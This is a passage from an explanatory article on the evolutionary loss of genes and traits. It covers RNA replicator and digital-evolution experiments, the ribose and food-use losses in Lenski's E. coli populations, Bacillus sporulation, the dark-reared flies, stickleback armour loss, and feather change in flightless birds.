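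Parasites of about 220 bases, which had lost the entire gene, appeared within two rounds. But the hosts survived, still about 2,040 bases long and carrying the gene. Each round diluted the RNA fivefold, which corresponds to about 2.3 doublings, or about 280 over the whole experiment. Spiegelman's RNA lost 83% of its length in almost the same number of doublings.

This is not a controlled comparison, because the two experiments differ in other ways. For instance, the Japanese host RNA had already been through 128 rounds of an earlier evolution experiment. The parasites allow a closer comparison because they shared droplets with the hosts, arose from the same RNA and used the same enzyme. They lost the gene almost at once because neighbouring RNAs supplied its product. In 1967 the experimenters supplied that product to every molecule, so nothing opposed the advantage of faster copying. Such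 fast loss depends on both an outside source for the function and selection that rewards little besides copying speed.

The hosts also changed. When Furubayashi and colleagues mixed the original host with an equal amount of an early parasite, the host multiplied less than twofold while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold when mixed with the same parasite. New parasites also appeared, about 500 and 1,000 bases long. They retained part of the replicase gene but could not replicate alone.

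Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to round 240. By then, the single starting RNA had given rise to three host lineages and two parasite lineages, which coexisted for roughly the last 50 rounds. One host's replicase could copy all five. Two other runs, both started from the mixture at round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages, though with different mutations. Most of the added complexity was in the interactions between molecules, and the hosts did not acquire new genes. When the researchers restarted the system with one clone from each lineage, one host soon died out.

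Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) studied a related system in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*. They began with separate RNAs for two cooperating enzymes, one for copying and one for metabolism. The RNAs became joined in a single longer molecule, even though longer molecules copy more slowly. Joining avoids the risk that one of the two genes will be left behind when a droplet splits.

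### When copies are also destroyed

The number of copies a molecule leaves depends on how long it lasts as well as how fast it forms. Speed matters most early in a reaction, when the replicase enzyme is plentiful. Once RNA has taken up nearly all the enzyme, Biebricher explains, the molecule that binds free enzyme fastest can outcompete others even if it is copied more slowly. RNA also stops being copied when two matching strands stick together, because the enzyme cannot copy double strands. In one simulation of two competing RNAs, the one that was copied faster took most of the enzyme first, the one that bound enzyme better then displaced it from most of that enzyme, and the two settled into a stable mixture.

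Sijbren Otto's group at the University of Groningen found a case in which destroying replicators favours the larger ones. The replicators are not RNA but ring-shaped molecules, made of three or six identical units, that stack into fibres. The ends of a fibre help more rings of the same size to form, and stirring breaks the fibres into pieces that also grow. According to Sciworthy's *For the first time, large self-replicating molecules win evolution*, the three-unit rings form more easily and normally outcompete the six-unit rings. The group then added one chemical that drives the rings to form and another that breaks them down, so that both processes ran continuously. The three-unit rings broke down faster, and the six-unit rings outcompeted them.

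These rings differ only in how many identical units they contain, so the result is little evidence of whether a molecule would keep a gene. But it does show that the advantage of small size depends on the conditions. Spiegelman's procedure diluted every molecule equally, whatever its length, so longer molecules could not offset their slower copying by lasting longer.

### Programs that copy themselves

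A computer program can also copy itself with occasional errors and compete for resources. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, the resources are processor time and memory. Ray wrote an ancestor of 80 instructions that could copy itself, and let it multiply with mutations. Shorter programs soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions because they had lost the copying code, and they reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Like the RNA parasites, they could not multiply without hosts. Hosts that resisted them evolved, and so did programs that exploited the parasites.

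In Tierra, the pressure to shrink depends partly on how processor time is divided among programs. If every program gets the same amount, shorter programs finish more copies. In some runs under this setting, programs shrank to 22 instructions and could still copy themselves. Most of the advantage of being short disappears if processor time rises in proportion to length.

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, observed a similar start in simulated molecules that act as small programs. Their hand-designed replicator copied other molecules with a small chance of error. Short parasites arose almost immediately, and the replicators grew shorter as well. The replicators then evolved a way to slow copying down. Selection favoured this because fast copying also helped the parasites, and slowing it narrowed their speed advantage.

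Avida, a later system in the same tradition, rewards programs for doing something besides copying themselves. A program gets extra processor time for carrying out a logical operation on numbers it receives, and harder operations bring more. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the operations. In 23 of them, programs evolved that could perform the hardest operation, which tests whether two numbers match digit by digit. In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only that operation, and none evolved it. Programs normally evolved it by building on code for simpler operations, which they kept while it brought them extra processor time. That code added to the work of copying, as the replicase gene did for Spiegelman's RNA, but in Avida the extra processor time more than made up for the added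 work.

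## Laboratory experiments on microbes and flies

Spiegelman's RNA could lose most of its sequence because the experimenters supplied the enzyme that the sequence used to encode. A bacterium in a flask still has to build almost everything it needs, so it can lose less of its genome. Experiments on bacteria and flies measure how much these populations lose, and some show whether selection or mutation alone caused the loss.

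### Separating selection from drift

Researchers start several populations from the same ancestor and keep them apart under identical conditions. Different mutations arise in each population. If all the populations lose the same trait early, selection is the most likely cause, though a gene that breaks unusually often can produce the same pattern. If each population loses different traits at a steady pace, drift is more likely.

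Bacteria also survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it compete against its descendants in one flask. A harmless genetic marker that changes colony colour distinguishes the two. Fitness in these experiments is the ratio of the two growth rates, so a strain with a fitness of 1.014 grows 1.4% faster than its rival.

To see what mutation does when selection is weak, researchers repeatedly pick one bacterial colony at random and spread its cells on a new plate. Each colony descends from a single cell, so every transfer is a bottleneck, and any mutation in that cell passes to the whole line, even if it is mildly harmful. In *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators* (2025), the bacteria grew for about 26 generations between bottlenecks. Some selection remains, because faster-growing mutants become more common within a colony as it grows. *Selection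 in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* (2022) examines this bias.

### How twelve populations lost the use of ribose

The best-known experiment with replicate populations began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli*. Their only usable food is a little glucose. Every day the researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations.

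The ancestor could also digest ribose, another sugar. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) found that mutants unable to use ribose had taken over seven of the twelve populations by generation 500. By generation 2,000 they made up at least 97% of every population.

This looked like selection, but Cooper noticed that the ancestor also produced such mutants remarkably often, at about 5.4 per 100,000 cells per generation. At *E. coli*'s usual mutation rate, the whole stretch of ribose genes should have only about 0.35 mutations per 100,000 cells, most of them harmless. The high rate came from a mobile piece of DNA next to the genes. In all 18 mutants that Cooper and colleagues examined, a deletion began exactly at its edge.

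Losing the genes also helped the bacteria. Seven new mutants with no other known changes grew on average 1.4% faster than the ancestor on glucose. Cooper suggests that the benefit came from silencing the ribose genes. It did not come from having less DNA to copy, since deletions of 2,000 and 7,000 DNA letters helped about equally.

We can calculate how long the mutants would have needed to reach half of a population in three cases:

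| Cause of the loss | Calculation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | ln 2 / 0.000054 | 12,800 |
| Selection alone, starting from one cell in 30 million | log₂(30,000,000) / 0.014 | 1,774 |
| Both, starting from the mutants present after one day | log₂(1 / 0.000512) / 0.014 | 781 |

The last two rows use base-2 logarithms because a 1.4% faster growth rate multiplies the ratio of mutants to other cells by 2^0.014 per generation. That corresponds to a selection coefficient (s) of just under 0.01. Cooper gives 18,519 generations for mutation alone, but by then only 37% of the cells would still have working ribose genes. The share with working genes would fall to half after about 12,800 generations.

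Even 781 generations is too long to explain the seven populations in which the mutants had taken over by generation 500. Other mutations, each raising fitness by about 10%, were spreading at the time. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so a ribose deletion could spread along with a more beneficial mutation in the same cell, which geneticists call *hitchhiking*. In a few populations, the ribose mutants temporarily became rarer instead, probably because a more beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell that could still use ribose.

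### The dispute over the other unused foods

Cooper also tested the evolved bacteria on plates with 95 different food sources and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Of the 64 foods that gave reliable readings, the populations as a group had become worse at using nine by generation 2,000, 16 by generation 10,000, and still 16 by generation 20,000. Most of the losses therefore came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest.

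Three populations provided a further test because defects in DNA repair had raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. If mutation alone were destroying unused genes, these *mutators* should have lost far more of them than the other populations, but at generation 20,000 the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper concluded that most losses were side effects of mutations that improved growth on glucose, a form of pleiotropy. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Funchain and colleagues, mutators put through severe bottlenecks declined in fitness, and their losses were scattered rather than clustered early.

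Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, came to a different conclusion about Lenski's populations. They measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food in shaken cultures, and they followed them to generation 50,000. In the table below, each count is one strain on one food, compared with the ancestor:

| Strains | Generation | Faster growth | Slower growth |
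|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Ordinary mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

Even after 50,000 generations, strains with an ordinary mutation rate had improved on unused foods more often than they had declined. Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the dye test had shown losses, so this choice should, if anything, have exaggerated the decline. Five of the seven mutator strains by then grew more slowly than the ancestor, or not at all, on nearly every unused food.

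The two tests disagreed because the dye measures respiration in unshaken plates, and respiration predicted growth poorly. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow. Even when Leiby and Marx left out the combinations with only respiration or only growth, the dye readings explained just 18% of the variation in growth rate. The readings had fallen even on glucose, the food to which the bacteria had adapted. The evolved strains seem to have become worse at changing the dye's colour whatever they ate, which produced the appearance of early, parallel losses.

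The neutral formula ln 2 / u helps explain the late decline of the mutators. *E. coli* normally makes about five errors per ten billion DNA letters copied. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 letters would have a half-life of about 1.4 million generations, even if every error disabled it. At a hundred times that error rate, the half-life is about 14,000 generations, which is short enough for decay to show by generation 50,000. The true half-life of a single gene is longer because many errors are harmless, but digesting a food usually takes several genes, which shortens the half-life of the ability.

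Leiby and Marx also found signs of partly damaged proteins. Random changes often make a protein less stable, and cooler conditions can compensate. When they retested the strains from generation 50,000 at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, mutators recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains.

Selection still explains some of the losses. The ribose result holds because it comes from direct competition between mutants and their ancestor. Cooper also measured growth rates, without relying on the dye, and found that growth had declined at very high and very low temperatures, mostly within the first 2,000 generations. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that only tests of individual mutations could determine which losses were side effects of adaptation.

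*The Origins of Specialization* (2014), a commentary on the dispute, gives a possible reason the bacteria lost so little. A cell fed only glucose must make all its other components itself, and the reactions for doing so share intermediate products with those for digesting other foods. The flasks also held food other than glucose. The bacteria excrete acetate, and nearly all the populations had become better at using it by generation 20,000. In one population, a strain had evolved to feed on the remains of dead cells. Some of the "unused" abilities were therefore probably in use, a possibility Lahti and colleagues warned about in their discussion of hidden functions.

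### Spore formation in *Bacillus*

*Bacillus subtilis* survives starvation as a spore, but a culture that regularly receives fresh food has little need for spores. Heather Maughan and colleagues grew five populations under such conditions. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007) analyzed these populations statistically and found that mutation alone could explain the loss of spore formation in four of the five. It also found some evidence that selection had contributed.

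Mutation alone can destroy spore formation in a laboratory, even though the models that Karakoç and colleagues cite predict that this would take around 100 million generations. One reason for the difference may be the number of genes involved. According to Karakoç and colleagues, about 5% of the genome, or roughly 210,000 DNA letters, is devoted to making spores. At the species' normal rate of substitutions, these genes together would acquire about seven mutations per 100,000 generations. If every one of those mutations stopped spore formation, the ability would have a half-life of only about 10,000 generations. Most would not, so the real half-life is longer, but one serious mutation can stop spore formation long before the whole set of genes has decayed. A higher mutation rate would also speed up the loss, and *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* (2020) notes that a strain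 from earlier work of this kind had mutations in its DNA repair genes.

These populations also lost the ability to grow on a minimal medium, in which a cell must make many of its own components. Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues (2006), in *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, attributed this loss to selection in one of two growth environments but could not determine the cause in the other.

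Selection can also reduce spore formation quickly. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, gave four cultures fresh food every 56 hours for 11 transfers, or about 110 generations. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and continued to decline. All five sequenced strains that made fewer spores had mutations in the chain of signals that starts spore formation, four of them in the gene *kinA*. Neutral mutations would be unlikely to spread so fast or occur so often in the same gene.

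None of the cultures lost spore formation entirely. A minority of cells made spores faster than the ancestor, with no detected genetic change. Occasional shortages may have moved the peak of Lahti and colleagues' fitness curve to a lower value instead of removing it. In the 2020 domestication study, a wild strain of *B. subtilis* also kept spore formation when it evolved in rich medium.

Cells rarely switch on their spore genes while food is plentiful, which saves most of the energy that spores require, but they still have to copy the DNA. Karakoç and colleagues asked whether the small amount of energy used for copying could make selection for deletions remove the genes faster than neutral substitutions disable them. In *Bacillus*, substitutions are nearly three times as common as deletions, so a deletion must be about 2.8 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral mutation. By the formula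 in the theory section, this requires the effective population size (Ne) times s to be about 1.3. They calculate that a deletion of about 1,000 letters, roughly one gene, can pass that threshold. They also say it is still unresolved how much selection and drift each contribute to the loss of spore formation.

### Deleted genes and a minimal cell

Deletions are easier to test than most mutations, because a researcher can make the same deletion in an unevolved cell and measure its effect. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, did this with *Salmonella enterica*. They first found that deletion rates differed more than 200-fold across 11 places on the chromosome. About a quarter of the deletions they tested increased fitness in at least one growth condition. They then grew normal bacteria in rich medium for 1,000 generations. Some deletions spread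 to the whole population, and recreating these in the original strain substantially increased its fitness.

The recreated deletions are strong evidence of selection, but they do not show that most gene loss is adaptive. About three-quarters of the tested deletions did not help in any of the conditions, and a deletion that helps in rich medium may be harmful in other environments. Differences in deletion rate also affect which genes disappear first, as they did with the ribose genes.

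Experiments give little support to the idea that gene loss is beneficial because it shortens the genome. *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* (Lee and Marx, 2012) found that 80% of the populations of another bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*, lost many of the same genes within 1,500 generations. Selection favoured the loss of those particular genes, not the shorter genome itself. Similarly, the benefit of the ribose deletions did not depend on their length.

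Engineers have taken gene loss much further. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, they removed 428 genes from a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium whose genome is already small. This left a minimal cell with a genome of 531,000 letters, 51% smaller than the original. It divided about every 180 minutes, compared with about 60 for the cell it came from. Many genes that a cell can survive without still help it grow, and the engineers had to keep some of these "quasi-essential" genes to get a workable cell.

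In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) then let a minimal cell of this kind evolve. Removing the genes had reduced its fitness by more than half, but it regained the loss within 2,000 generations. Its mutation rate was no higher than that of the non-minimal cell, although both rates were the highest yet reported in bacteria. The culture contained no other organisms from which it could acquire genes, so the recovery must have come from changes to the genes it still had, not from regaining the ones it had lost.

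### Flies in the dark

Animals reproduce too slowly for most experiments of this length, but one line of fruit flies has lived in darkness since 1954. Researchers in Japan keep the flies in bottles inside a light-proof can and feed them a poor diet. *Genome Features of "Dark-Fly", a Drosophila Line Reared Long-Term* (Izutsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) describes the line after 57 years, or about 1,400 generations, in the dark. The flies laid more eggs in darkness than in light, which suggests some adaptation. Their genome contained about 220,000 single-letter differences.

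The flies still have eyes, which is unsurprising if eyes reduce their fitness only slightly. If vision depends on a hundred genes, and mutation disables each of them once in a million generations, the neutral formula gives an 87% chance that none has been lost after 1,400 generations. If eyes greatly reduced fitness, they could have been lost faster, but only if suitable mutations were available.

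There is only one dark line, so it is hard to tell which of the genetic differences matter. *Dynamics of Dark-Fly Genome Under Environmental Selections* (2015) tried to solve this problem by mixing dark-reared flies with ordinary ones and breeding the mixture in darkness and under a normal light cycle. If a stretch of the dark-reared flies' DNA becomes more common in darkness but not in light, it probably helps flies live in the dark. The study produced a list of candidate genes.

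The comparison with ordinary flies has another weakness. Unlike Lenski's group, the Japanese researchers had no frozen ancestor. *Back to the light, coevolution between vision and olfaction in the "Dark-flies"* (2020) reports that the original control flies, kept in normal light, were lost in 2002 and replaced with flies of the same strain from the original source. Differences between the dark line and these replacements may reflect their separate histories as well as darkness. The dark line also had a poor diet, while the original control flies ate standard cornmeal.

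### Limits of short experiments in constant conditions

Even 50,000 generations is too short to reveal small fitness disadvantages. In a population of 30 million, a mutation that starts in one cell needs a selective advantage (s) of at least about 0.0003 to reach half the population in that time. By Lynch and Marinov's accounting, many *E. coli* genes would reduce fitness by less than that if they became useless, so they would persist throughout such an experiment despite selection against them. Short experiments therefore mainly detect the loss of traits that reduce fitness more or that mutations disable unusually easily.

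Laboratory conditions also determine which traits count as useless. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019) points out that natural environments vary in food and stress, while many experiments supply a single food under steady conditions. Such experiments favour mutations that disable functions the bacteria don't need in the lab, and cannot measure how often wild bacteria would need those functions again. Lenski's flasks also contain no other species that could supply a lost gene or take over its function.

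An experiment's feeding cycle can be too short to test the benefit of forming spores. Karakoç and colleagues calculate that if a starving *Bacillus* cell can cut its energy use to a hundredth of the normal rate, making and reviving a spore saves energy only if starvation lasts longer than about 32 days. Sagarin and colleagues renewed the food every 56 hours, so their cultures never starved that long.

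## Wild populations after predators disappear

Unlike a laboratory flask, a lake has predators and winters, but nobody controls what happens in it. To measure how fast a wild population loses a trait, biologists need to know what changed in its surroundings and when. As in the laboratory, they also need several populations that went through the same change. Some lakes in southern Alaska meet these conditions. Fisheries managers poisoned the lakes in known years to remove unwanted fish, and sticklebacks from the sea later moved in on their own or were released there by biologists.

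### The armour and its gene

The threespine stickleback is a small fish that lives in northern seas, lakes and streams. Sticklebacks in the sea have a row of 30 to 36 bony plates along each side. After the glaciers melted, 10,000 to 20,000 years ago, sea sticklebacks colonised many new lakes and streams. Most lake populations on the Pacific coast of North America now consist of "low-plated" fish, with fewer than ten plates a side.

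Armour plates limit a stickleback's injuries and make escape more likely once a predator has the fish in its mouth, but they may also slow its getaway before capture. Lakes tend to have fewer predatory fish than the sea and more places to hide, so the armour is less useful there. Lahti and colleagues also report that sticklebacks grow more slowly while they build plates in fresh water, but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains fewer of the dissolved minerals that bone needs.

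In *Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles*, Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues (2005) traced most of the difference in plates to one gene. They followed DNA markers through crosses between sea and lake fish to narrow the search to a short stretch of one chromosome. Then they compared fully plated and low-plated fish from a single Californian population. The two groups differed most sharply inside *Ectodysplasin*, or *Eda*, a gene for a signalling protein that helps form hair, teeth and sweat glands in mammals. To test the gene, they injected the mouse version into low-plated embryos. Three of the 14 fish that took it up grew extra plates, while none of 33 untreated siblings did.

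The team also built a family tree of *Eda* sequences from around the Northern Hemisphere. Low-plated fish from 14 of 15 populations fell on the same branch, whereas a tree based on 25 other genes grouped the fish by geography. The populations had lost their armour separately, but nearly all through the same old version of the gene. The exception was a Japanese stream, where a different low-plated variant had arisen.

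Colosimo and colleagues estimated the age of the shared variant by counting silent DNA changes. The low-plated and fully plated versions differ at about 1.9% of silent sites, compared with 1.4% for two groups of Japanese sticklebacks that separated about two million years ago and 5.9% for two stickleback species that separated about ten million years ago. The variant's age should therefore lie between two and ten million years. Scaling in proportion from either comparison gives roughly three million years, which makes the variant far older than the lakes.

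The low-plate variant survives in the sea because a stickleback with only one copy usually still grows a full row of plates. Among fully plated fish, eight of 109 caught in California and one of 302 caught in British Columbia carried a single copy, so the variant made up 3.7% and 0.2% of the copies of the gene in those fish. Many sea sticklebacks swim into fresh water to breed, and some mate with residents, so the variant keeps returning to the sea.

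The low-plated variant is a working version of *Eda* that changes only four of the protein's amino acids. Its effect may come from changes in how much protein the fish makes. In people, mutations that damage *Eda* impair hair, teeth and sweat glands together. Colosimo and colleagues suggest that the milder stickleback variant avoids such side effects, which would help explain why selection has repeatedly favored it.

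### Loberg Lake, year by year

In October 1982 managers poisoned Loberg Lake to improve it for anglers. The sticklebacks they killed were all low-plated. Sea-run fish found their way in at some point between 1983 and 1988, and Bell, Aguirre and Buck (2004), in *Twelve Years of Contemporary Armor Evolution in a Threespine Stickleback Population*, sampled their descendants every year from 1990:

| Year | Fish examined | Fully plated | Low-plated |
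|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 59 | 96% | 0% |
| 1991 | 100 | 76% | 16% |
| 1992 | 621 | 78% | 15% |
| 1993 | 334 | 39% | 31% |
| 1994 | 3,240 | 40% | 46% |
| 1995 | 2,287 | 37% | 50% |
| 1996 | 1,948 | 37% | 48% |
| 1997 | 1,113 | 28% | 56% |
| 1998 | 770 | 26% | 58% |
| 1999 | 6,582 | 20% | 66% |
| 2000 | 3,348 | 17% | 69% |
| 2001 | 3,304 | 11% | 75% |

The rest had intermediate patterns. Sticklebacks in the area usually breed at two years old, so the low-plated form took five or six generations to go from absent in the sample to three-quarters of the population. By 2017 it had reached 96% (Aguirre, Reid and colleagues, 2022, *Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback*).

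The number of plates on low-plated fish changed much more slowly. The average fell from 6.82 plates a side in 1992 to 6.37 in 2001, about a quarter of the way to the 5.08 of the population that the managers had killed. Aguirre and colleagues see no clear trend since. *Eda* largely determines whether a fish has a full row, but many genes of small effect determine how many plates a low-plated fish has.

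The low-plated fish appear to have descended mainly from sea-run fish, not from survivors of the poisoning. Bell and colleagues compared gill rakers, the comb-like filters with which the fish strain food. The 1990 fish had 22.3 on average, the same as sea-run fish nearby, against 20.8 in the old lake population and 18.1 in the nearest stream. A few survivors or strays might still have contributed the low-plated variant. Bell and colleagues did not test why low plating was advantageous. The lake also still had some predators. Managers stock it with trout and salmon every year, though anglers catch most of them before they grow large enough to eat sticklebacks.

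To found new populations, the same researchers put about 3,000 sea-run fish into Cheney Lake in 2009 and a similar number into Scout Lake in 2011, after managers had poisoned both lakes. Low-plated fish made up 33% of the Cheney population after seven years and 21% of the Scout population after six. The first fish born in each lake still had nearly the body shape of their sea-run parents, so growing up in fresh water had little direct effect on shape. The shape changed over later generations.

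### What selection acts on

In spring 2006, researchers at the University of British Columbia put about 45 sea sticklebacks into each of four freshwater ponds to find out why the low-plated variant spreads. Every fish had one copy of each version of *Eda*, so both versions started equally common among the offspring. The team sampled 50 young fish from each pond ten times over a year.

From October to May, the results were consistent with the idea that armour reduces fitness in fresh water. The fully plated version of the gene fell from 67% to 49% of all copies, which implies a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.52 against it. Fish with the low-plated version were larger in October and survived the winter better. Of the first fish to breed, 95% had at least one copy of the low-plated version.

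But the low-plated version had already fallen from about half of all copies in July to a third in October. That implies a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.50 against it, before most of the fish had finished growing their plates. This fall and the later rise nearly cancelled out. In May the low-plated version made up 51.6% of copies among the adults, close to its share when their generation began. Fish with one copy of each version did worst in the early months and best over the winter, although they have an intermediate number of plates.

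Plates cannot explain the early losses, so *Eda* or a gene close to it must affect something else that matters to young fish. Aguirre and colleagues note that this stretch of DNA also influences body shape, schooling and the sense organs that detect moving water. They cite a later experimental cross in which fish with two freshwater copies survived at twice the rate of fish with two marine copies. Selection on this part of the genome can be very strong, but it is uncertain how much of that selection acts on the armour.

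### Why stored variants are fast

The low-plated variant was already present when the fish reached the lakes, so they did not have to wait for a mutation. The arithmetic from the theory section gives an idea of how much time this saved. Suppose 3,000 fish found a lake, bringing 6,000 copies of *Eda*, and suppose each low-plated copy has an advantage of s = 0.5. (This is generous to a new mutation, since a single copy has little effect on the plates.) A new copy with so large an advantage has about a 58% chance of escaping early extinction. If suitable mutations arise once per million copies per generation, the average wait for a successful one is

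1 / (6,000 × 0.000001 × 0.58) ≈ 290 generations

If the variant is already present at 0.2%, the lower of the two frequencies that Colosimo and colleagues found in the sea, the founders bring about 12 copies. The chance that all 12 die out is roughly 3 in 100,000. Starting with 12 copies also shortens the spread to half the population from about 21 generations to 15, but nearly all the time saved comes from not having to wait for a new mutation. That wait would probably be longer than calculated, because few mutations in *Eda* would reduce the plates without doing harm elsewhere.

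Many things changed besides armour. Roberts Kingman, Vyas and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting future from past*, examined the whole genome in Loberg, Cheney and Scout lakes. According to a summary by Aguirre and colleagues, the study identified 344 stretches of DNA with a version that does well in fresh water. In 138 of them, that version rose from almost nothing to about half of all copies within about five generations. In Cheney Lake, the low-plated version of *Eda* went from under 1% to 60%, so its ratio to the fully plated version grew at least 147-fold, or about 2.7-fold per generation.

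That is more than a single gene is likely to produce, even with the large advantages measured in experiments. Simulations in the 2021 study suggested that neighbouring variants spread faster because they were inherited together. *Rare jackpot individuals drive rapid adaptation in Threespine Stickleback* (Kwakye, Reid and colleagues, 2026) traced these groups of variants to a few unusual sea-run fish, called "jackpot carriers", using the genomes of hundreds of fish from Scout Lake and from the sea-run population that founded it. A typical sea-run fish had about two freshwater variants across the 280 stretches of DNA compared. A jackpot carrier has at least 5% of the full set, in large unbroken blocks, probably because it has a recent freshwater ancestor. Earlier studies estimated that about one sea-run fish in a thousand is a jackpot carrier, so the 3,047 founders of Scout Lake should have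 included about three.

Most of the other founders left few descendants. Catches in Scout Lake fell from 1.08 fish per trap-hour in 2012 to 0.03 in 2014. Jackpot carriers accounted for 1 of 96 fish sampled in 2013, 23 of 48 in 2014, 84 of 96 in 2015, and every fish sampled in 2017 and 2020. In simulations, the population adapted at the observed pace only if the founders included some carriers. Kwakye and colleagues could not tell whether carriers survived better or bred more successfully.

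*Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* (Kwakye, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar crash and takeover in Cheney Lake and in Warfle Lake, whose population was founded in 2019. In each lake, 70% to 81% of the carriers had freshwater variants in the stretch of DNA that contains *Eda*. But when the researchers ranked 280 stretches by how common freshwater variants were among carriers, the top tenth for Scout and the top tenth for Cheney had no stretches in common. The loss of armour was repeatable, but many of the other genetic changes depended on which few fish happened to be among the founders. Some of *Eda*'s rise may also be due to hitchhiking, as with the ribose deletions in Lenski's bacteria, because the variant arrived in the same blocks of DNA as other useful ones.

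### Armour that came back

Sticklebacks in Lake Washington, in Seattle, evolved in the opposite direction, toward more armor. Kitano, Bolnick and colleagues (2008), in *Reverse Evolution of Armor Plates in the Threespine Stickleback*, compared old samples with fish they caught in 2005. Fully plated fish made up 6% of the population in the late 1960s, 40% in 1976 and 49% in 2005.

The lake had become clearer in the meantime. Until 1971 its water was so cloudy with algae that a white disc lowered from the surface disappeared one or two metres down. After efforts to reduce the nutrients that fed the algae took effect, the disc stayed visible to 3.4 metres in 1973 and to six or seven from 1976 on. Cutthroat trout, the sticklebacks' main predator there, hunt by sight. A model of their hunting suggested that the clearer water let them search about eight times as much of the lake.

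Fully plated fish could also have come in from the sea through the ship canal that has joined the lake to Puget Sound since 1917. Kitano and colleagues tested this with DNA. Without selection, migrants would have had to make up 15% of the population in every generation to explain the change between 1969 and 1976, but the genetic estimates were below 0.2%. Fish with more marine ancestry also did not have more plates. At the estimated level of migration, explaining the change requires a selection coefficient (s) of 0.58 to 0.72 in favor of the fully plated form during those years, and only 0.01 to 0.03 afterwards.

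The evidence that trout caused the change is circumstantial. The timing fits, and the sticklebacks also became larger, which helps against predators that cannot open their mouths very wide. But the number of trout did not rise, and Kitano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clearer water caused the change.

The reversal was possible because the lake still had both versions of *Eda*, and a small number of migrants from the sea helped keep the version for full plating available. In Lenski's experiment, by contrast, once a ribose deletion had taken over a flask, no cell there had the missing genes and none could arrive from outside. Similarly, if every fish in an isolated lake were low-plated, full plating could return only through a migrant or a new mutation.

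### Places where the armour stays

Consistent armour loss is less widespread than the Alaskan lakes suggest. *Genomic Patterns of Parallel Divergence Across Demographically Heterogeneous Stickleback Populations*, a study of fish in eastern Canada, notes that researchers suspected early on that it was largely confined to western North America and parts of Europe. One likely reason is that North Atlantic sticklebacks have fewer freshwater variants. Aguirre and colleagues report that studies have found such variants at about five times as many places in the genome in the north-eastern Pacific as in the North Atlantic, where sticklebacks arrived much later.

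Both forms can also persist side by side. *Maintenance of a genetic polymorphism with disruptive natural selection in stickleback* (2014) describes a population that has kept both, in which adults with one copy of each version of *Eda* are scarcer than random mating would produce. There is no such shortage among embryos, so the mixed fish must die at a higher rate as they grow, which means selection works against them.

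Where lake fish do lose their armour, the evidence goes back further than the recent introductions. *Reply to MacColl*, part of a continuing debate about how independent these populations are, cites ancient DNA from fish that colonised lakes at the end of the ice age. That DNA shows the same general trends towards freshwater forms seen in modern lakes.

### Wings, legs and feathers

Flightless birds extend the record from decades to millions of years. Nobody watched them lose flight, so the dates come from geology and DNA. But birds have lost flight many times, and flight depends on many parts of the body, so biologists can compare how fast each part changes.

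The large parts can change early, as the legs of the Aldabra rails did, and the flight muscles of island birds that still fly.

In *Feather evolution following flight loss in crown group birds*, Saitta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) measured feathers on museum skins of 30 kinds of flightless bird and their closest flying relatives. The sample covers 27 separate losses of flight, from about 80 million years ago in the ancestors of the ostrich to about 15,000 years ago in a steamer-duck.

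A flight feather has a central shaft with barbs branching off on both sides, and smaller barbules that hook the barbs together into a smooth surface. In flying birds the two sides differ, with the barbs usually set at a wider angle on the trailing side. Saitta and colleagues estimated how fast species diverge in each trait, on a common scale that allows comparison between traits:

| Trait | Rate in flying birds | Rate in flightless birds |
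|---|---|---|
| Wing length relative to body mass | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Body mass | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Lower leg length relative to body mass | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Width of feather shaft relative to length | below 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Barb angle, trailing side relative to leading side | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Barb density, trailing side relative to leading side | 0.02 | 1.88 |

Body size and proportions mostly changed faster than feather structure. The last row is a puzzling exception, because a different analysis of the same trait found no clear effect of flightlessness. The top row is also hard to interpret. Relative wing length falls if the wing shrinks or if the bird gets heavier, and flightless birds tend to get heavier because they no longer have to lift themselves off the ground.

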